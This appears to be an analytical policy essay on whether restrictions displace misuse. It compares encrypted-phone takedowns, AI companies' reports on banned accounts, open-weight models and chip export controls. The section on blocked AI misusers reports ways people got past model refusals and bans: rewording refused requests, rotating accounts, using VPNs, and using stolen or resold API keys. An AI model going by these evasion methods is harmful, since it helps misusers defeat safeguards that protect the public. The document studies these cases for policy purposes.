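The next service that users moved to, a new phone called Anom, was run by the FBI itself. In 2018 the FBI had shut down an earlier service, Phantom Secure, and recruited a developer who was working on Anom. The developer added a master key for the FBI and sold the phones through distributors whom criminals already trusted. When the authorities closed Sky ECC's parent company in March 2021, the number of active Anom users rose from 3,000 to 9,000, according to SecurityWeek's *‘What’s the Price Today?’*. One distributor recommended Anom by contrasting it with the two services that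 police had broken.

| Service | Users or devices | What police obtained | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EncroChat | Over 60,000 users | 115 million conversations | 6,558 arrests by June 2023 |
| Sky ECC | About 170,000 users | Over a billion messages | Over 1,200 convictions in the Belgian cases |
| Anom | Over 12,000 devices | 27 million messages | About 1,200 arrests by February 2025 |

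*Already more than 1,200 people convicted in Sky ECC cases* (Belga News Agency) gives the Belgian total, and *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California) gives the Anom figures. For both EncroChat and Anom, there was roughly one arrest for every ten users or devices. The comparison is imprecise because some of those arrested may never have owned one of the phones.

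In these cases displacement helped the police. A closed network is useful only if a user's partners join it too, so the phones gathered traffickers in one place, and carrying one was itself a reason for suspicion. In the displacement formula, r was low for these users, and for many of them the substitute was worse than an ordinary phone. Traffickers speak carefully when they think the police are listening, but Anom's users trusted their phones enough to send each other photographs of cocaine.

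The advantage shrank as criminals adapted. Eurojust's *International operation takes down another encrypted messaging service used by criminals* (2024) describes Matrix, an invitation-only service that ran on more than 40 servers. Police read its messages for three months. By then criminals had scattered to smaller and custom-built services, which made investigations harder. Other criminals use the same apps as everybody else, so finding one on a phone doesn't help investigators identify them. The European Commission cites a 2025 Europol assessment that criminals increasingly use end-to-end encrypted apps.

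None of these figures shows how many people gave up secure phones altogether. The Australian Federal Police counted more than 14,000 Phantom Secure devices in Australia before the closure and 1,659 active Anom devices there later. Those Anom devices could have replaced at most about 12% of the Phantom Secure devices, but the other owners could have switched to EncroChat, Sky ECC or a free app.

### What misusers do after an AI company blocks them

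AI companies' reports on the accounts they ban contain the best direct evidence of what blocked users do next. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The simplest response it describes is to ask again in different words. A Turkish company was building a system for manipulating elections in Malaysia, and Claude identified one of its documents as political defamation. The operator negotiated milder wording and carried on building. In the Central African Republic, a man producing Russian propaganda asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and he switched to a version that relied on anonymous sources.

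Other users get more accounts. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts while his program wrote fake news in batches of 15 headlines. To get around Anthropic's block on their country, Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location. OpenAI (2025) banned a group of accounts that seemed to belong to a single Russian-speaking malware developer. ChatGPT had refused the developer's plainly malicious requests (IT Brew, 2025), but much of the code in malware looks like ordinary programming.

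More capable groups steal access from paying customers. Programs connect to a hosted model with an API key, a kind of password that identifies the customer. A French-speaking activist wrote a scanner that searched public software packages for keys accidentally left in them. He ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys, and mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners. He targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations, and got inside at least 14. Separately, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others.

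A market now supplies such keys to people who cannot steal their own. Thieves sell them to brokers, who supply resellers that offer cheap access and replace each key when it stops working. Some sellers also cheat their customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised discounted Claude access, secretly sent buyers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole the buyers' own Claude logins. Criminals who buy access this way risk being deceived by their supplier, as Anom's customers were, though by thieves rather than the police.

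One Russian-speaking group wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to get the model, all of which failed. Keys stolen from an AI supplier still gave it access to ordinary Claude models, and it used those to continue its attacks.

Many misusers also combine models from several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably Russian, that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. WPTV's *‘Evolution, not revolution’* notes that many of the networks OpenAI had disrupted used ChatGPT alongside models such as Claude. People who already use two suppliers hardly need to look for a substitute when one refuses. But using several models doesn't prove displacement, since honest customers do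 it too, often because one model writes better and another makes videos.

### The people who leave

All these reports are limited because a company sees people who try again on its own service, but rarely those who leave. If 100 people get a refusal and 90 never return, the company cannot tell whether those 90 gave up or downloaded an open-weight model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the most capable attackers may avoid hosted models altogether to escape monitoring, so the reports probably understate what such attackers do.

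Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable or new, so the reports leave out people who ask once, get a refusal and close the window. The reports therefore show that displacement happens and how, but they greatly overrepresent people who persist.

Companies can partly correct for this by sharing information. OpenAI noticed a banned user returning and told Anthropic, which then found a Claude account producing batches of fifty fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. Neither company could have seen the whole pattern alone. But when someone runs a model on their own computer, no company receives such a tip.

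Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in these cases, apart from one attempt at distillation. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Perhaps the stronger filters on Fable 5 deterred them, in which case some used a weaker model from the same company instead. But the public could use Fable 5 for only about nine weeks of the period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

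### Whether restriction hides misuse

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting AI without offering a supervised alternative moves people from places where somebody can monitor them to places where nobody can. The idea is plausible, but the paper's evidence for it is mixed.

Its strongest example is chip smuggling. American prosecutors broke up a network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Some trade did move into a hidden channel, but nobody can say whether smuggling replaced most of the blocked trade or a small part of it without knowing how many chips buyers would have imported legally without the controls.

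A second piece of evidence is a survey by the research company Gartner, in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees used prohibited AI tools. This use was hidden from employers, but the companies that ran these public tools could still see it. The 69% is also a share of organisations rather than employees, so one employee using a prohibited tool is enough to include an organisation of ten thousand.

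The paper also cites the growth of local AI. By 2025 Hugging Face offered more than two million public models, and free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio made it easy to run small ones at home. This shows that substitutes are plentiful, but not that restriction drove people to them. Almost nobody restricted open-weight models during those years, and people also run models at home to save money or keep their data private. Download counts for models altered to remove their refusals would likewise show interest, but not how many downloaders had first been refused by a model or meant harm.

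Lawful customers are moving towards open-weight models as well. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. By 2026 these models handled about 61% of the traffic among its top models. Most of the rise must have come before the June 2026 licence order, so low prices probably explain much of it.

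*The Open-Weight Paradox* opposes restrictions on publishing weights, yet published weights make unmonitored use possible. Its argument applies better to restrictions on hosted models, because a refused user can move to an open-weight model, where the developer can neither refuse nor record the next request. The stolen keys support the argument better than the paper's own examples do, because attackers who use them look like honest customers. The encrypted phones are a counterexample, since traffickers who moved to a supposedly more private service revealed more to the police than before. Investigators should not expect to repeat the Anom operation with open-weight models run at home, because those models have no operator to infiltrate.

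The paper suggests offering affordable access to monitored services. This is sound for people with lawful work, because it would keep many of them where a developer can notice a problem, but it offers nothing to users whose purpose the service would refuse.

### Casual and persistent misusers

Technical skill used to be a reasonable guide to who would get around a control. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each from 0 to 100 for how worrying its use of AI was. Skill had only a 0.28 correlation with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, partly because less skilled people had started using Claude inside networks they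 had broken into. The study included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and better detection may explain some of the rise.

Persistence is therefore a better dividing line than skill. The activist with the stolen keys worked alone but was willing to spend weeks getting access. According to Anthropic, Moonshot used hundreds of fraudulent accounts and had more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, a degree of persistence few individuals could match.

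The next table gives rough ranges for b (defeating the control), s (switching) and r (quality of the substitute) in the displacement formula when someone wants hacking help from a well-protected hosted model.

| Type of misuser | b | s | r | Misuse left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 0.02–0.15 | 0.2–0.6 | 0.4–0.9 | 10–61% |
| Persistent | 0.3–0.9 | 0.7–1 | 0.4–0.9 | 50–99% |

The values of r are the best supported. In the British and American government tests of hacking, Kimi K3 scored 42% as high as the best American models, while GLM-5.3 produced 89% as many working exploits as Claude Mythos Preview. Test scores are only a crude measure of harm, and the range leaves out abilities that only the newest hosted model has. For casual users, b roughly follows the failure rates of refusals and filters in developers' own tests. For persistent users, it is a judgement based on how often experts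 succeed given enough time. The values of s are guesses guided by the crime studies and the phone cases.

A control on a hosted model probably prevents between 39% and 90% of casual misuse, but it might prevent anywhere from almost none to half of persistent misuse. For casual users, s is the largest source of uncertainty. With the other two values at their midpoints, raising s from 0.2 to 0.6 increases the remaining misuse by 24 percentage points. Varying r across its whole range changes it by 18 points, and varying b changes it by 10. Developers spend heavily on measuring b, and independent testers track r, but nobody regularly measures s.

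Police could help measure where people go when a safeguard stops them. Belgian investigators learned about the encrypted messaging service Sky ECC from phones they had seized, and Dutch police discovered another, Matrix, on the phone of a convicted murderer. Investigators could use seized computers to learn which AI models a suspect tried, in what order, and what the suspect did after a refusal.

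## How encryption and AI differ as things to control

Opponents of AI controls often cite the encryption controls of the 1990s as proof that governments cannot contain software. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites them this way when discussing export controls for advanced AI. An essay in Just Security predicts that export controls on open-weight models would be "porous and ineffective", and proposes deciding how to release each model based on its risks. The chip maker Nvidia has cited the Clipper chip against proposals to build controls into AI hardware.

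### More qualified lessons

Vermeer compares four technologies in his RAND study and rates them on the features that matter most for control:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Falling | No | No |
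| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Training a leading AI model resembles nuclear technology because it takes a great deal of money and thousands of chips, while running a small published model is more like running the encryption program PGP. How far the history of encryption controls applies to AI therefore depends on which of these activities a control is meant to stop.

Vermeer attributes the early success of the encryption controls to the NSA's 1979 agreement with universities. That agreement broke down as businesses came to need encryption and felt shut out of the decisions. He warns governments against relying heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights, and against policies that set national security against the economy.

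For AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop, Vermeer prefers the way genetic engineering was governed as a model. In the early 1970s, biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In 1975, about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for resuming them. This worked because a fairly small group of researchers agreed about the danger. AI developers have no such agreement. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, but even many of its signatories ignored it.

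Brundage and colleagues wanted AI researchers to borrow methods from fields with more experience of misuse, such as computer security. Their examples include attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses and reporting flaws privately to developers. Anthropic's bounty programmes use both methods. A developer can adopt them whether or not the export controls of the 1990s were a good idea.

### A short formula and a very large file

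A cipher can be very short. In 1995 the British programmer Adam Back wrote RSA in a few lines of code, and people printed them on T-shirts. Mathematicians can also discover the same cipher independently. Researchers at the British agency GCHQ had worked out public-key cryptography in secret before Diffie and Hellman published it, so British secrecy did not keep the idea from others for long.

Building a frontier model takes chips and money as well as ideas. This difference favours control until a developer publishes the weights.

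### Strong enough and best available

For practical purposes, a cipher either keeps an eavesdropper out or it doesn't. A criminal with a sound 128-bit program gains nothing from a better one, so a single good foreign product could fully replace the American ones. AI models vary in how capable they are, and the best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by some months. A control on a new ability can therefore still be useful when weaker substitutes are available.

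This also favours control, but only for tasks where the difference in quality matters. A fraudster who needs a believable e-mail doesn't need this year's best model. A developer should therefore identify which tasks a new model makes possible for the first time, which can't be determined from its overall lead on a benchmark.

Fixed legal thresholds are also awkward for AI models because models go out of date. A limit on training computation will apply only to the leading developers at first, but to many ordinary companies a few years later. The 40-bit limit similarly made less sense the longer it stayed in force.

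### Hiding a crime and helping with it

Encryption can hide a bank robber's plans, but the robber still has to know how to rob a bank. An AI model can supply missing knowledge or do some of the work. Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018 that AI would lower the cost of attacks, so more people could carry them out. Their example was spear phishing, in which a fraudster researches each victim and writes a personal message. This used to take too much labour to do on a large scale, but AI can now do much of the work.

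This is the best reason to accept stricter controls on AI than on encryption. Vermeer, too, thinks the spread of encryption probably posed smaller security risks than the ones people now consider for AI. If a model could help thousands of people make a biological weapon, a control that stopped most of them would be worth a lot of inconvenience.

But the same difference creates other opportunities to stop the harm. Someone with instructions for making a virus still needs equipment and materials, and companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are buying. Misuse of a model often has later steps that a bank, a laboratory supplier or a network administrator can notice, whereas police who cannot read an encrypted message may never learn that a crime is being planned. A model's safeguards therefore don't have to stop all misuse on their own, and a developer can make them less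 strict where those other defences are good.

### Police keys and refusals

Giving police copies of decryption keys and weakening ciphers both put law-abiding users at risk. Vermeer notes that export-grade encryption contributed to vulnerabilities revealed in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard used by public safety organisations. Those vulnerabilities exposed the kind of people the export controls were supposed to help.

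A refusal doesn't create this danger, so the engineers' main objection to key escrow doesn't apply to it. This counts substantially in favour of AI safeguards. A wrong refusal can still leave someone less safe, as when hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in.

The security objection does apply to other AI controls. Conversations stored for monitoring are worth stealing, and a remote switch for turning off models or chips would be worth attacking. Critics should use this objection against monitoring and remote control, where it is strong, and a different one against refusals, such as the harm they do to lawful researchers.

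### Rules from the state and rules from the developer

In the 1990s the US government imposed controls on encryption that most of the industry opposed, whereas most AI safeguards come from the developers themselves. This makes AI safeguards much easier to apply and repair. It also avoids many of the constitutional problems, because the First Amendment restricts the government and not private companies.

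Voluntary AI safeguards give users less protection against bad rules than the government's encryption controls did. A company that disliked the encryption licence could lobby Congress or sue, and independent experts examined the government's reasons, whereas a biologist who thinks a filter is too broad can complain to the developer or change supplier. Voluntary safeguards also depend on every important developer wanting them.

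The order of June 2026 briefly revived the older conflict, and some customers reacted as foreign buyers of encryption had. Lawfare reports that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, encouraged customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". Customers who accept a safeguard from a developer may leave if a foreign government imposes it.

### Controlling the chips

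Nuclear technology shows why hardware matters. President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever built or acquired them, although dozens could have. Governments tried to keep the knowledge secret, but they concentrated on things they could monitor, such as uranium, plutonium and missiles. They might be able to control AI in a similar way by monitoring specialised chips.

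Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for sending advanced AI chips to China. The first rule covered only chips that exceeded two limits, one on how fast a chip calculates and one on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia slowed down only the data exchange and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. The government restricted these chips too a year later, but DeepSeek had enough H800s to train a very capable model on about 2,000 of them. Like the 40-bit browsers, the A800 and H800 were export editions designed to fit just under a legal limit, but they were far more useful to their buyers than the browsers were.

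Despite chip controls, Chinese AI models are not far behind American ones. This supports another essay in Just Security, which argues that export controls still impose costs and delays in fields such as chipmaking machinery but can no longer determine who leads in AI. However, the small gap alone doesn't show that the controls failed, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been able to buy every chip they wanted.

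### Chips that stay abroad

A company that cannot import a chip can rent one in another country and use it over the internet. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the chip controls this way (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send or transfer advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

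"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

760 chips, each performing a million billion operations per second, would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American rule of January 2025. The same chips could run about a dozen copies of Kimi K3 if the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for one copy were H100s. The rule is therefore much better suited to slowing the training of new models than to stopping people from using existing ones.

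A Chinese company could rent fewer chips in each of several data centres. To train one model on all of those chips, it would have to connect the data centres, and the rule counts data centres that work together over a network as one. The company could run separate copies of a finished model without connecting the data centres.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The recommendation systems of online shops and social networks are exempt (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that somebody will pass them on. American companies are exempt there if they file monthly reports.

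The June order treated the use of a model as an export, which was legally doubtful. The November rule mostly avoids this problem by controlling physical chips according to how they are used. Its treatment of chips already abroad is probably its weakest part legally, and Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about existing data centres contestable. In practice, the rule depends on suppliers knowing who their customers are and on the government being willing to investigate. A Chinese company that rents through a front company may go unnoticed. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes American policy as caught between making deals with China and enforcing the controls firmly, and predicts something in between.

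### Chips that report where they are

Smugglers can also send chips to a permitted country and then move them. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have some means of checking their location. One proposed method works as follows:

1. A trusted server in, for example, Singapore sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends it back.
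3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds. Smugglers can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but they cannot make it seem much closer. They could, however, extract the private key and put it in a computer in Singapore, so the method depends on how well the chip protects its key.

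In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, objected to building kill switches and back doors into chips. He cited Clipper as a warning that a deliberate weakness gives attackers a target and destroys customers' trust. He also rejected the comparison with features for finding or erasing a lost phone, because those are optional and the owner controls them.

Supporters of location checks reply that a chip can report roughly where it is without letting anyone read its data or turn it off. They are right that this is very different from Clipper, which gave the government a way to decrypt conversations. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. The check is therefore technically possible, but a smuggler would not install optional software.

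Nvidia's argument is much stronger against a kill switch. A hostile government or a criminal who gained control of one could shut down hospitals and companies that had bought their chips legally. With location checks alone, the authorities learn from a failed check only that a chip may have been smuggled, and they still have to find it or punish the seller. The objection about trust also has some force against location checks, however. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any, but a required tracking function would make such denials harder to believe.

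Location checks would not stop remote access. If a Chinese company rented a chip in Malaysia over the internet, the chip would pass the check because it would still be at the location listed in its paperwork.

### Where an export control can still act

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is useful if many people have to pass through it and somebody can refuse them. Published weights don't meet this test because anyone who has them can copy them. Large supplies of chips come closer, since few companies can make the chips and large data centres are hard to hide.

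The American rule of November formally abolished the licence category that the Biden administration had created for model weights, and extended controls on chips. The chip controls can make it harder for a Chinese developer to train its next open-weight model, but they cannot stop people from downloading one it has already released.
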